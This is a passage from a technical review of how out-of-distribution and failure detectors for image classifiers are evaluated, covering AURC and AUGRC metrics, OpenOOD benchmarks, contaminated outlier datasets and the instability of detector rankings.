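The difference matters most for errors with very high scores, a few of which can dominate AURC. If the bus moved from second place to first, AURC would rise by 0.20, from 0.30 to 0.50. An error moving from fourth place to third would add only 0.07. In general, with N inputs, an error that moves from place k + 1 to place k adds 1/(kN) to AURC but always adds 1/N² to AUGRC, which is 0.04 here.

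On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues found that one method had both a more accurate classifier and a better ranking of errors than its rival, but a worse AURC. The cause was a few confident mistakes on images that were ambiguous or mislabelled. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three of 13 methods on five of six datasets. Selective risk is still the right quantity at a single chosen threshold, where a user wants to know how often accepted predictions are wrong. The objection is to averaging it over all thresholds, as AURC does.

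AUGRC also has a simple meaning. In a large test set it is the probability that a randomly chosen input is misclassified and also scores higher than a second randomly chosen input. With a for the classifier's accuracy on the whole test set, and AUROC_f for the probability that a correct prediction scores higher than a wrong one,

AUGRC = a(1 − a)(1 − AUROC_f) + ½(1 − a)²

A better classifier lowers the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), and so does a better ranking of its errors. This is deliberate, because some detectors come with their own training method, which changes the classifier. Jaeger and colleagues give the example of ConfidNet, which trains an extra module to predict whether the classifier is right. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ConfidNet ranked errors better than a baseline that averages softmax outputs over random versions of a network. But the baseline had the better AURC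 on both datasets because its classifier made fewer errors.

### Do the rankings change?

Jaeger and colleagues built a benchmark called FD-Shifts to compare detectors from several research fields as detectors of errors. It covers ordinary test images, corrupted images, new subtypes of known classes and entirely new classes. The results for MSP and MaxLogit with a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 show the main pattern (AURC × 1,000, lower is better):

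| Test data | MSP | MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 93 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 as outliers | 226 | 221 |
| CIFAR-10 with TinyImageNet as outliers | 198 | 191 |
| CIFAR-10 with SVHN as outliers | 429 | 421 |

MaxLogit is better when the test contains new classes and worse when it doesn't. The same pattern held more widely, with a softmax baseline, either plain MSP or the averaged version, best or nearly best on every kind of test except new classes. Methods from the outlier detection literature led on far-OOD classes but mostly lost that lead on near-OOD ones. No method beat the simple baseline on every kind of test.

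Comparisons down a column of this table are less meaningful. SVHN's test set is about 2.6 times as large as CIFAR-10's, so outliers make up most of the combined data, and every accepted outlier counts as an error. If the benchmark used the full test sets, even a perfect detector would score about 380 with SVHN and 160 with CIFAR-100. Like AUPR, AURC and AUGRC depend on the proportion of outliers in the data.

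Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding often makes MSP look worse than it is. A vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 produced top probabilities so close to 1 that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounded many of them to exactly 1, which made them impossible to rank against each other. Switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised the AUROC for separating correct and incorrect predictions from 86% to 95%.

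Guérin and colleagues compared six detectors on their 27 datasets, scoring them on how well they caught outliers and how well they caught errors. The datasets paired each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN with three sets of new classes, three kinds of image distortion and three adversarial attacks. The two ways of scoring gave different rankings. Outside-the-Box, a detector that flags inputs whose features fall outside the range seen in training, caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out in the same way for outliers. The benefit of adding ReAct to MSP or the energy score was also clearer for errors. For every detector that needed a threshold, Guérin and colleagues used the one with the best F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Their results therefore show what the detectors could achieve with a well-chosen threshold, which is more than an operator can count on.

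More recent studies also found that the ranking of methods depends on the goal. Using both AURC and AUGRC, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, found that simple probability scores were best at catching misclassifications, while other kinds of score were best at detecting outliers. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, ranked 14 methods by how well they identified regret, the part of a classifier's error that the best possible classifier would avoid. On CIFAR-10 images with about fifty human labels each, this ranking correlated at 0.96 with the ranking by a normalised form of AURC, but at only 0.18 with the ranking by near-OOD detection and 0.04 with the ranking by far-OOD detection.

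Paplhám and colleagues also explain why no single score can be best for every task. The ideal score for separating two datasets compares how likely the input is under each, without using class labels. The ideal score for catching errors is the probability that the classifier is wrong. For example, the classifier may well mislabel a blurred image of a familiar tank, even though the image is unlikely to be an outlier.

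### When a correct prediction still needs a flag

The argument for failure detection is weaker when nobody can check whether a prediction is correct. Suppose a radar develops a fault, and the classifier happens to label the first twenty distorted images correctly. Under failure detection, a detector that flags them has made twenty mistakes. An operator would probably still want to know about the fault, because the accuracy measured before deployment no longer applies and the classifier may do worse on the next twenty images. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) take this stricter view in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, where their definition of risk counts every accepted outlier as a failure.

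A classifier's low confidence is also an unreliable sign that an input is unfamiliar. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found that classifiers trained on ImageNet were as confident about pictures of striped textures as about familiar images. They were much less confident about ImageNet photographs that show several objects, although these are in-distribution. The paper also warns against flagging too many inputs. Many applications need a classifier that still works on noisy inputs or images from a new hospital's scanner, and in those cases a correct prediction is more useful than a flag.

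Whether to test for failure detection or OOD detection often depends on what should happen after an input is flagged. If the only response is to discard the prediction, discarding a correct one is a pure loss, so failure detection seems the better test. If a flag can also lead someone to inspect the sensor or collect new training data, detecting unfamiliar inputs is useful even when the predictions are correct. *Unified Classification and Rejection* (2023) separates unfamiliar inputs from ambiguous ones. Its classifier has an extra output for outliers and rejects an input as OOD if that output has the highest probability. Otherwise, it rejects the input as ambiguous if the probability of the most probable known class falls below a threshold.

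Li, Sha and colleagues likewise use two scores with separate thresholds, one for outliers and one for likely errors. They evaluated the system with F1, which here combines the share of accepted predictions that are correct with the share of ID inputs that are both accepted and labelled correctly. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, adding a nearest-neighbour score to MSP raised the best achievable F1 from 57.0 to 58.3 on far-OOD data, but only from 67.4 to 67.7 on near-OOD data.

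Those figures use the best thresholds for the test data. In another experiment, the same team set the thresholds for MSP and ReAct with CIFAR-10 as the outliers, then tested them with handwritten digits as the outliers. The combination had an F1 of 26.0, which was 1.6 points higher than MSP alone (24.4) but 5.9 points lower than it would have been with thresholds chosen on the digits (31.9).

### What the errors cost

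Accepting 95% of ID inputs is a convention, and it may be a poor one for a particular use. A better threshold depends on how common outliers are and on how much each kind of error costs. If a share π of inputs are outliers, the average cost per input is

cost = (1 − π) × (cost of a false alarm) × P(S_in < t) + π × (cost of a miss) × P(S_out ≥ t)

The middle detector from the earlier normal model, whose ID and outlier scores have means of 2 and 0 and the same spread, gives a concrete case. For that detector the cost is lowest at

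t = 1 + ½ ln(πR / (1 − π))

where R is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. For 10,000 radar images, 100 of which show unknown vehicles, the best thresholds are:

| R | Best threshold | False alarms | Unknown vehicles missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.15 | 160 | 56 |
| 27 | 0.36 | 500 | 36 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 1,580 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 2.16 | 5,560 | 2 |

Using the usual 95% threshold (second row) here amounts to deciding that a miss is 27 times as bad as a false alarm. If half of the images showed unknown vehicles, the same threshold would be right only if a miss were about a quarter as bad as a false alarm, and few people who report FPR95 have either ratio in mind.

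Which detector is preferable can also depend on whether false alarms or misses do more harm. The ranking of the three detectors with an AUROC of 92.1% reversed when the priority changed from few false alarms to few misses. Evaluators therefore have to decide how much worse one error is than the other before they compare detectors, or at least before they choose one.

Costs can bring the two goals together as well. In the classic model of a classifier that may decline to answer, which *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) sets out, declining has a fixed cost, and the best rule is to decline whenever the expected cost of answering is higher. If a wrong answer costs 1 and declining costs 0.1, the classifier should decline whenever its chance of error exceeds 10%. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) extends this to outliers,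 with a cost c_in for rejecting an ID input, c_out for accepting an outlier, and 1 − c_in − c_out for accepting a misclassified ID input. The best rule is then to reject an input x when

(1 − c_in − c_out) × e(x) + c_out × p_out(x) / p_in(x) > c_in

Here e(x) is the probability that the classifier is wrong if x is in-distribution, and p_out(x) / p_in(x) compares how likely x is among outliers with how likely it is among ID inputs. The formula has no separate term for how common outliers are, so the costs have to reflect it.

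Suppose c_in is 0.1 and c_out is 0.5. A familiar-looking tank with a 30% chance of error and a ratio of 0.02 gives 0.12 + 0.01 = 0.13, which is above 0.1, so the system rejects it as a likely error. The system also rejects a strange image that the classifier is 99% sure about, with a ratio of 0.5, because it gives 0.004 + 0.25 = 0.254. MSP alone would tend to accept the second image, and a pure outlier detector would accept the first. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) proves that several ways of stating the problem lead to the same class of optimal rules, and contrasts these with existing detectors that output a single score. In practice, p_out(x) is the difficult term because it describes outliers that the engineer has not yet seen.

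## How are the outlier datasets chosen, and what does the choice change?

ODIN's miss rate differs greatly between TinyImageNet and house numbers, so a result can depend heavily on the choice of outliers. OpenOOD, a code library with a set of benchmarks, addresses this by fixing the outlier datasets in advance.

### What OpenOOD contains

In the first version, from 2022, Yang and colleagues collected nine benchmarks. One tests whether a detector can find defects in industrial products. Four divide the classes of a single dataset into known and unknown ones, and the other four pair a whole ID dataset with several outlier datasets. Zhang and colleagues concentrated on the paired design in version 1.5, which has four standard benchmarks:

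| ID data | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

ImageNet-1K is the standard large collection of photographs, with 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training images. ImageNet-200 keeps 200 of those classes so that experiments need less compute. The outlier datasets include MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, Places365, which contains scenes, and a subset of iNaturalist, which contains plants. SSB-hard takes 980 categories from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains ImageNet-1K. The main results are two averages of AUROC, one over the near-OOD datasets and one over the far-OOD datasets.

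Version 1.5 also has a full-spectrum setting for the two ImageNet benchmarks. It keeps the same outliers but adds covariate-shifted images of known classes to the ID test set. These come from ImageNet-C (blur, noise and other corruptions), ImageNet-R (changes of style, such as paintings) and ImageNet-V2 (a newly collected test set). A detector now has to accept a blurred dog and still flag an unknown animal. On ImageNet-1K, this lowered the near-OOD AUROC of most detectors by more than 10 points. MSP fell from 76.0% to 60.8%, below GradNorm, a gradient-based detector that fell from 73.0% to 62.7%.

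The full-spectrum setting follows the majority view that a detector should not flag covariate shift. However, the classifier labelled only 54% of the enlarged ID set correctly, compared with 76% of the ordinary one, so full-spectrum AUROC penalises a detector for flagging many images the classifier mislabels.

### Where the pairings come from

Zhang and colleagues followed the usual practice of taking public datasets whose classes do not overlap with the ID classes. Researchers had built many of these datasets for other purposes, such as studying texture recognition (Textures) or training programs to read house numbers (SVHN). They did not draw them from inputs that a deployed classifier had encountered.

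A representative sample of outliers may not be possible. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, introduced NINCO, a hand-checked outlier dataset for ImageNet-1K. They acknowledge that they did not choose its classes at random, because nobody can sample at random from all the concepts that might turn up. Sampling is easier, at least in principle, for one particular use. For example, the unknown vehicles in a radar's view depend on where it is pointed, and an operator could record some of them.

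The division into near-OOD and far-OOD also rests on judgement. In the first OpenOOD, near-OOD datasets were supposed to have only a semantic shift, while far-OOD datasets also had an obvious covariate shift. Version 1.5 groups the CIFAR outliers by content. For CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet are near-OOD because they also show specific objects, while the datasets of digits, textures or scenes are far-OOD. Zhang and colleagues found similarity of content too ambiguous for ImageNet, which has 1,000 varied classes, so they grouped its outlier datasets by how well detectors had performed on them. This moved iNaturalist and OpenImage-O from near-OOD, where the first version had placed them, to far-OOD.

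The common observation that detectors do worse on ImageNet's near-OOD group is therefore partly circular, because datasets were put in that group when detectors did poorly on them. When datasets are grouped by content instead, the near-OOD group isn't always harder. On CIFAR-100, MSP did slightly worse on far-OOD data (77.8% AUROC) than on near-OOD data (80.3%).

### The case for a common benchmark

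Before OpenOOD, every team could choose its own outliers, and Yang and colleagues complained that some papers reported only the datasets on which their method did well. Scores on other benchmarks were above 99%, which left no room for meaningful improvement. Teams using the same datasets also prepared the images differently. Zhang and colleagues charted the test data in more than 100 papers from leading conferences and found no consistent pattern, even after the first OpenOOD came out.

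OpenOOD v1.5 evaluates 40 methods in one code library and repeats each training run three times for the smaller datasets and ImageNet-200. It uses separate outliers for tuning and testing. Zhang and colleagues left out older resized versions of TinyImageNet and LSUN because resizing had left visible artefacts, which a detector could use to identify the outliers regardless of their content.

Another advantage of a fixed list is that all detectors are tested on the same images. One rival framework selects ImageNet outliers by the score of the detector under test, so MSP and ASH would each get a different "hardest" group. ImageNet-O, an outlier set in the first OpenOOD, consists of images that had fooled a single ResNet-50, so it is likely to be unfair to similar networks using MSP.

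Using standard outlier datasets makes results repeatable, but mistakes in those datasets affect every study that uses them. Their shared use also makes them worth checking, and several teams have now done so.

### Familiar objects among the outliers

An outlier dataset may include images of classes that the classifier was trained to recognize. In their 2021 paper on semantically coherent detection, Yang and colleagues found that about 15% of the TinyImageNet test images, a standard outlier set for CIFAR-10, showed CIFAR-10 classes. For instance, TinyImageNet has golden retrievers and Chihuahuas, and CIFAR-10 has a dog class. On a version of the test that counted these images as ID, ODIN's FPR95 was 55%, compared with 0.46% on the original.

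The change was so large because of the threshold. The relabelled images made up more than a tenth of the new ID set, so a detector had to accept at least half of them to accept 95% of the set. At a threshold low enough to do this, ODIN also accepted 55% of the true outliers. ODIN had been separating CIFAR-10 from TinyImageNet, and could hardly tell a TinyImageNet image of a dog from other TinyImageNet images. OpenOOD removes the overlapping images that this paper identified, including more than 1,200 from TinyImageNet in the CIFAR-10 benchmark.

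Bitterwolf and colleagues found the same defect, often worse, in the ImageNet outlier sets. They checked 400 random images from each dataset, ignored the few unclear ones, and counted those that showed an object from any ImageNet-1K class. Sometimes a whole category overlapped with an ImageNet class, as hayfields in Places did with hay. In other cases the ImageNet object was incidental, such as a plate beside a table knife or a zebra among the striped textures.

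Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, later measured the effect of cleaning with a recent classifier, EVA02-L, a large vision transformer. They tried 21 detectors on each full dataset and on the cleaned part of its 400-image sample, and reported the best FPR95 each time:

| Outlier dataset | Images with ID objects | Best FPR95, full dataset | Best FPR95, cleaned sample |
|---|---|---|---|
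| Places | 59.5% | 25.3% | 9.2% |
| Species | 57.0% | 40.2% | 15.1% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% | 30.0% | 7.3% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 33.1% | 24.0% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 21.2% | 9.7% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 18.0% | 12.3% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% |

FPR95 fell on all 11 datasets, from an average of 22.6% to 12.2%. The figures for individual datasets are imprecise because each cleaned sample has only 151 to 383 images.

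Contamination can also distort comparisons, because a better classifier is more likely to recognise the familiar object. In one image of an empty desert road, a vision transformer recognised a roadside pole and accepted the image, which counted as a mistake. A weaker ResNet-50 recognised nothing and was scored as correct for rejecting the image. When Bitterwolf and colleagues cleaned the Species sample, one vision transformer's FPR95 fell by 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis detector but only 25.6 points with MSP, so the contaminated images had hidden part of the difference between the two detectors.

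The percentages in the table may still overstate the effect of contamination. An ideal detector that scored all the true outliers in SSB-hard below every ID image, but treated the contaminated 41.6% as ordinary ID images, would have an AUROC of 0.584 × 100% + 0.416 × 50% = 79%. EVA02-L reached 92.7% on the full dataset, so it must have given most of the contaminated images unusually low scores. Many of them presumably have an unfamiliar main subject with something familiar in the background. Bitterwolf and colleagues count an image as contaminated if any ID object is visible, even in the background. Under that rule, flagging such an image is an error, though an operator might well want it flagged.

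NINCO avoids the question by excluding every such image. Its creators checked each image themselves, with a classifier's five most likely ImageNet classes on screen as a reminder, and dropped any that were ambiguous. For one vision transformer, the best detector was Mahalanobis on NINCO but ViM on the older datasets. ViM combines the logits with a measure of how far the feature vector strays from the main directions of variation in the training data. The change in best detector can't be attributed to cleaning alone, because NINCO also contains different classes.

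### New class or new source?

Even a clean outlier set may differ from the ID data in ways unrelated to new classes. Photographs from another website, for example, may have different framing, lighting or compression. A detector that responds to these differences will score well even if it cannot tell new classes from known ones.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) built the ImageNet-OOD dataset to separate the two effects. They took outliers from ImageNet-21K, which was collected in the same way as ImageNet-1K. To avoid contamination, they removed the ImageNet-1K classes and any broader or narrower categories, such as "frozen dessert", which includes ice cream. They also removed all living things because ImageNet's category tree handles them inconsistently. For instance, it does not place cattle under herbivores. After about 26 hours of manual selection and review, they had 31,807 images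 in 637 classes.

The team then averaged results over 13 convolutional networks. The table shows AUROC for five of the nine detectors. ASH-B is a version of ASH.

| Detector | ImageNet-1K vs OpenImage-O | ImageNet-1K vs ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R vs ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 48.0% |
| MaxLogit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 40.4% |
| Energy score | 87.6% | 79.9% | 38.9% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 35.9% |
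| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% | 46.2% |

On OpenImage-O, which comes from a different source, the newer detectors beat MSP by 3 to 5.5 points. On ImageNet-OOD, none of the nine detectors beat it by even one point. In the last column, the ID images are ImageNet-R's paintings and other renditions of known classes. All the values there are below 50%, so the detectors tended to score a known object in an unusual style as more out-of-distribution than an ordinary photograph of an unknown one. MSP did this too, but less than the others.

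ImageNet-R might be further from the training data, so the team grouped the images in both datasets by their distance from the nearest ImageNet-1K image, measured by a separate network. At equal distances, the energy score, ViM and ReAct still detected the changes of style more easily than the new classes.

MaxLogit's small gain over MSP on ImageNet-OOD came from giving higher scores to ID images that the classifier had mislabelled. It ranked the outliers about as MSP did. Those higher scores hurt it in failure detection, where MSP led by 2.8 points.

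A further experiment used five networks with random weights. An untrained network has no training distribution, so a detector attached to it should perform at chance, and on ImageNet-OOD the detectors came close to that. However, they rated blurred images as OOD and noisy ones as ID, so low-level image properties can affect the scores without any learning. This doesn't fully explain the results for trained networks, because the untrained ones tended to rate ImageNet-R as ID, while the trained ones rated it as OOD.

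OpenImage-O and ImageNet-OOD differ in content as well as source, most notably in the exclusion of living things, so the shrinking gains can't be attributed entirely to covariate shift, although the distance-matched comparison makes it a likely cause. The experiment also covers only convolutional networks and detectors available in 2023. Rozumnyi and colleagues report an AUROC of 96.2% on ImageNet-OOD for EVA02-L with its best detector, which shows that new classes from a familiar source can be detected. However, EVA02-L's earlier training included ImageNet-21K, the collection that supplied those outliers.

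Avoiding both contamination and covariate shift is hard. Taking outliers from the same source as the ID data reduces covariate shift but brings in more objects from the ID classes. In OpenOOD v1.5, SSB-hard comes from the wider ImageNet database, and more than 40% of its images are contaminated. NINCO is clean but comes mostly from other sources. The near-OOD average for ImageNet weights these two datasets equally.

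### A trained class labelled as an outlier

A benchmark can also fail because its "outliers" were in the training data. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports such a case on Tobacco, a collection of scanned documents. The split treated memos as outliers, and the detector being tested had an AUROC of 32.6%, well below chance. Two standard detectors, Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour, reached only 55.5% and 63.4%.

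The detector under test switches off parts of the network and records how the feature vector changes. It fits a normal distribution to these measurements for the ID training documents and gives a low score to any document far from the centre. As a check, Balachandran trained a linear classifier on the same measurements, using labels that marked which documents were memos, and it reached an AUROC of 1.000. The measurements therefore contained the information needed to separate memos from the rest, but the detector ranked them the wrong way round.

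This happened because the network had learned memos as one of its classes, and the detector had used training memos to define what was normal. The detector then correctly treated the test memos as familiar, which the benchmark counted as failure. When Balachandran deleted memos from the training data and trained new networks, the detector's AUROC rose to 91.1%, while the linear classifier's AUROC fell slightly to 98.5%. The research group that first proposed this kind of detector had avoided the mistake by keeping its own outlier class, advertisements, out of training.

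Balachandran turned the pattern into a test for other benchmarks. The test flags a split as suspicious if a classifier given the labels separates the outliers with an AUROC of at least 95% while the better of the two standard detectors stays below 65%. In experiments with CIFAR images, it flagged 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and one of 32 clean cases. These error rates are rough because all 52 cases came from four trained networks.

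The test flagged only one of 24 ordinary pairings of image datasets, a network trained on CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the outliers. This pair has no leak, but it is hard because many CIFAR-10 objects resemble finer CIFAR-100 classes. Leakage of this kind therefore seems unlikely when the outliers come from a separate dataset. The risk is greater when researchers create outliers by withholding classes, as they often do in radar studies with MSTAR. The withheld vehicles then have to be absent from the classifier's training data and from any reference images the detector uses.

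### Outliers from inside ImageNet

Fi-ImageNet-1k avoids both contamination and a change of source by taking its outliers from ImageNet-1K's own validation set, the 50,000 images that most benchmarks treat as purely in-distribution. Some of these images are mislabeled and show nothing from the 1,000 classes. For example, one shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, but is labeled "electric ray".

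Rozumnyi and colleagues started with the 2,597 images left without a class when an earlier project, ReImageNet, relabelled the whole validation set. Two experienced annotators judged each image independently. For each one, they had a description from the language model GPT-5.4, the results of a reverse image search, the original label, the most similar ImageNet classes according to a vision-language model, and a list of classes that people often confuse with the original one. If they disagreed, a third annotator joined them, and all three had to agree.

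The annotators accepted 655 images as outliers, requiring each to have a definite class outside ImageNet-1K. They found a valid ImageNet object in another 962 and set aside 980 as ambiguous. Even among the 474 images that ReImageNet's annotators had marked as belonging to no ImageNet class, 197 contained an ImageNet object, which suggests that this checking is difficult.

Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight classifiers trained on ImageNet labels, each with 21 detectors. The table shows the best FPR95 for three of the classifiers. DINOv3-7B is a very large network trained mostly without labels.

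| Classifier | NINCO | Fi-ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 59.4% | 80.2% |
| EVA02-L | 16.9% | 65.0% |
| DINOv3-7B | 18.1% | 64.4% |

The lowest figure was 64.4%. Sampling noise can't explain the gap, because with 655 images the standard error is below 2 points. Replacing ResNet-50 with EVA02-L removed nearly three quarters of the misses on NINCO but less than a fifth of those on Fi-ImageNet-1k.

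Image ambiguity is an unlikely explanation, because the images contain enough information to identify them. The annotators excluded 980 unclear cases, and SigLIP2-g, a vision-language model that compares images with written class names, had an FPR95 of 6.0% when given the names of the 522 outlier classes alongside the ImageNet names. The same model accepted 51% of the outliers when it had to rely on names of likely outliers suggested by GPT-5.4. However, distinguishing a barb from an electric ray is much easier for a model that has "Denison barb" on its list, and a detector normally has no such list.

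The annotators marked 358 of the 655 images as fine-grained, meaning that they show a close relative of the original class, such as another breed or a nearly identical instrument. These images were slightly harder to detect as outliers. With a simple score similar to MSP, eight vision-language models accepted an average of 83% of the fine-grained outliers and 76% of the rest, compared with 61% of the images in NINCO.

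How the images were selected is a more serious limitation. ImageNet's labellers had already assigned each one to a wrong class, so the dataset contains only outliers that people easily confused with a known class. A radar equivalent would include only unknown vehicles that an analyst had mistaken for one of the ten MSTAR types. It would be a useful test of the worst cases, but would give little indication of how often the detector misses an ordinary bus.

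The meaning of "out-of-distribution" is also unclear here. The 655 images are outliers by class, but they came through the same process as the rest of the validation set and make up about 1.3% of it. ImageNet's training images also went through that process and probably contain similar errors. Some classifiers may even have been trained on barbs labelled as electric rays. It would then be reasonable for a detector that measures similarity to the training data to accept another image of a barb.

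Fi-ImageNet-1k is therefore a better test than NINCO of whether a detector can recognise a new class when the image source gives no clue. But because it leaves out every outlier that people recognised as foreign, it is less informative about how a detector handles unfamiliar inputs in general. EVA02-L's scores of 16.9% on NINCO and 65.0% on Fi-ImageNet-1k can both be accurate, but neither estimates the share of outliers the model would miss in use.

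## Why does the ranking change with the classifier, the split and the dataset pair?

A harder outlier dataset often changes the order of the detectors because it lowers some detectors' scores more than others. The order can also change when researchers swap the ID and outlier datasets, withhold different classes, or train the same network in a different way.

### Sixteen dataset pairs

Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, compared MSP, ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector on 16 pairs of ID and outlier datasets. They used a ResNet-34 throughout and fixed each detector's settings without looking at any outliers. Mahalanobis had a higher AUROC than MSP on 14 pairs and beat ODIN on 12, but no detector beat another on all 16. Five of the pairs show the pattern:

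| ID data | Outliers | MSP | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 86.7% | 85.6% | 89.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 78.1% | 78.5% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 95.0% | 95.7% | 95.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 80.7% | 81.2% | 88.1% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 95.5% | 95.9% | 96.3% |

The first two rows use the same two datasets with their roles swapped, and Mahalanobis goes from best to worst. But counting wins exaggerates some of the differences. Six of the 16 pairs use SVHN as the ID data, and on those Mahalanobis never led MSP by more than 1.2 points.

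The ranking also changed with the amount of training data. When Tajwar and colleagues kept only a tenth of each training set, Mahalanobis beat ODIN on 3 pairs instead of 12. They attribute this to its covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary together. A ResNet-34 feature vector has 512 entries, so the matrix has more than 131,000 distinct values, which must be estimated from 5,000 images in the reduced CIFAR-10 training set. The classifier also got worse with less data, so the matrix may not be the whole explanation. Mahalanobis still did well with the reduced CIFAR-10 set and SVHN outliers, reaching 89.7% compared with 60.5% for MSP and 55.5% for ODIN. Tuning ODIN and Mahalanobis on outliers, a practice with its own problems, did not remove the reversal between them.

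### How the layout of the data picks the winner

Two artificial datasets in the same paper show how such reversals can arise. Each has two known classes of points on a plane. One detector is MSP on a linear classifier, which separates the classes with a straight line. The other gives a point a higher score the closer it is to its nearest training point. Both methods classify every ID test point correctly.

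In the first dataset, the known classes form tight clusters around (−10, −10) and (−2, −2), and the outliers cluster around (6.5, 6.5). A linear classifier's dividing line runs roughly midway between the known clusters, and the classifier is more confident about points farther from that line. The outliers are about 18 units from it and the known clusters about 6. MSP therefore gives every outlier a higher confidence score than any ID point and has an AUROC of 0%, while the distance detector has 100%. A radar classifier that told trucks from tanks by size could make the same mistake with an unknown vehicle larger than any tank in its training data.

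In the second dataset, the outliers lie between the classes, near the dividing line, so MSP has an AUROC of 100%. One known class includes a few stray points about one unit from the outliers. The other ID points form two widely spaced rings, and many of them are farther than that from their nearest training point, so the distance detector's AUROC is only 32.5%. A different distance rule, which averages the distance to each class's training points and uses the smaller average, gives 100%.

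Wang and Xiao (2026) prove in *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* that no change to a detector's score can improve AUROC on every possible dataset pair. Suppose one detector scores input x above input y, and another scores y above x. If the ID data consist only of copies of x and the outliers only of copies of y, the first detector has an AUROC of 100% and the second has 0%. Swapping x and y reverses the result. The only changes that never lower AUROC are those that keep all inputs in the same order, and these leave it unchanged.

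Nobody tests a detector on copies of a single image, so one detector could still rank first on every pair of datasets that matters in practice. We need experiments to find out how often real rankings reverse.

### The luck of the class split

Researchers who create outliers by withholding classes must choose which classes to withhold. There are 120 ways to choose seven known vehicles from the ten in MSTAR. For 600 known classes out of ImageNet's 1,000, the number of choices has 291 digits. Papers usually average results over three to five splits.

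Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier (2022), in *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested whether five splits are enough. They ran 1,000 trials of each of five detectors on several colour image datasets, changing the class split, the network's starting weights and the order of the training data each time. To imitate a typical paper, they then drew five results per detector, averaged them and recorded which detector came first, repeating this 10,000 times.

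Five trials are not enough to identify the best detector reliably. ODIN usually won most often, but temperature scaling (ODIN's first step on its own) and OpenMax (which adds an "other" class to the classifier's output) also had a substantial chance of winning on every dataset. On TinyImageNet, with AUPR-Out as the metric, all five detectors, including plain MSP, won more than 15% of the time.

Kirchheim and colleagues also counted how many trials a statistical test needed to tell two detectors apart. Five or fewer were enough in only six comparisons, and in some cases 1,000 were too few. A difference that can't be detected in 1,000 trials is probably too small to matter, so declaring one detector better after five trials does more harm than failing to find the better one.

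The experiment may overstate how much this problem would affect a careful study. As described, it draws each detector's five trials separately, and the test treats the two sets of results as independent. Running both detectors on the same splits and averaging the differences would cancel much of the variation in difficulty between splits. Three of the five detectors are also similar, since temperature scaling and ODIN both modify MSP.

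Even on a fixed split, results depend partly on chance. On five fixed splits of handwritten digits, MSP's AUROC varied considerably between training runs on the same split. A radar team could run all 120 splits of MSTAR, but it would need several training runs for each, and the results would still cover only the same ten vehicles.

### One network, 56 ways of training it

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, kept the network design and the ID data fixed and varied only the training. They collected 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet-1K and none of them for outlier detection. Twenty-two were trained on altered images, for example with changed colours or textures. Fifteen used adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small changes designed to fool it. Seven learned their features by comparing images, and ten used recent recipes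 that combine several techniques for higher accuracy. The last two were the original ResNet-50 and one with random, untrained filters.

Krumpl and colleagues ran 21 post-hoc detectors on every version. The eight outlier datasets were OpenOOD's five for ImageNet, two sets of small greyscale images (digits and clothing) and a set of synthetic test images. They sorted these datasets into near, far, extreme and synthetic categories.

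They then used an analysis of variance to divide the variation in AUROC among its possible sources. Some of it comes from interactions, which are effects of a combination of factors rather than of any one factor alone. Suppose detector A has an AUROC of 90% on one classifier and 70% on another, while detector B has 70% and 90%. Both detectors average 80%, and so do both classifiers, so all of the variation comes from which detector is paired with which classifier.

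| Source of variation in AUROC | Share |
|---|---|
| Outlier category | 34.2% |
| Classifier–detector interaction | 21.1% |
| Classifier | 9.7% |
| Interaction of all three factors | 8.7% |
| Detector | 7.1% |
| Detector–category interaction | 5.3% |
| Classifier–category interaction | 3.4% |
| Unexplained | 10.6% |

The outlier category accounts for the largest share of the variation, but by itself it only makes the test harder or easier for every detector. A ranking depends on how the detectors differ from one another. Their consistent differences, which a leaderboard is supposed to measure, account for 7.1% of the variation. The three interactions that involve the detector account for 35%, about five times as much.

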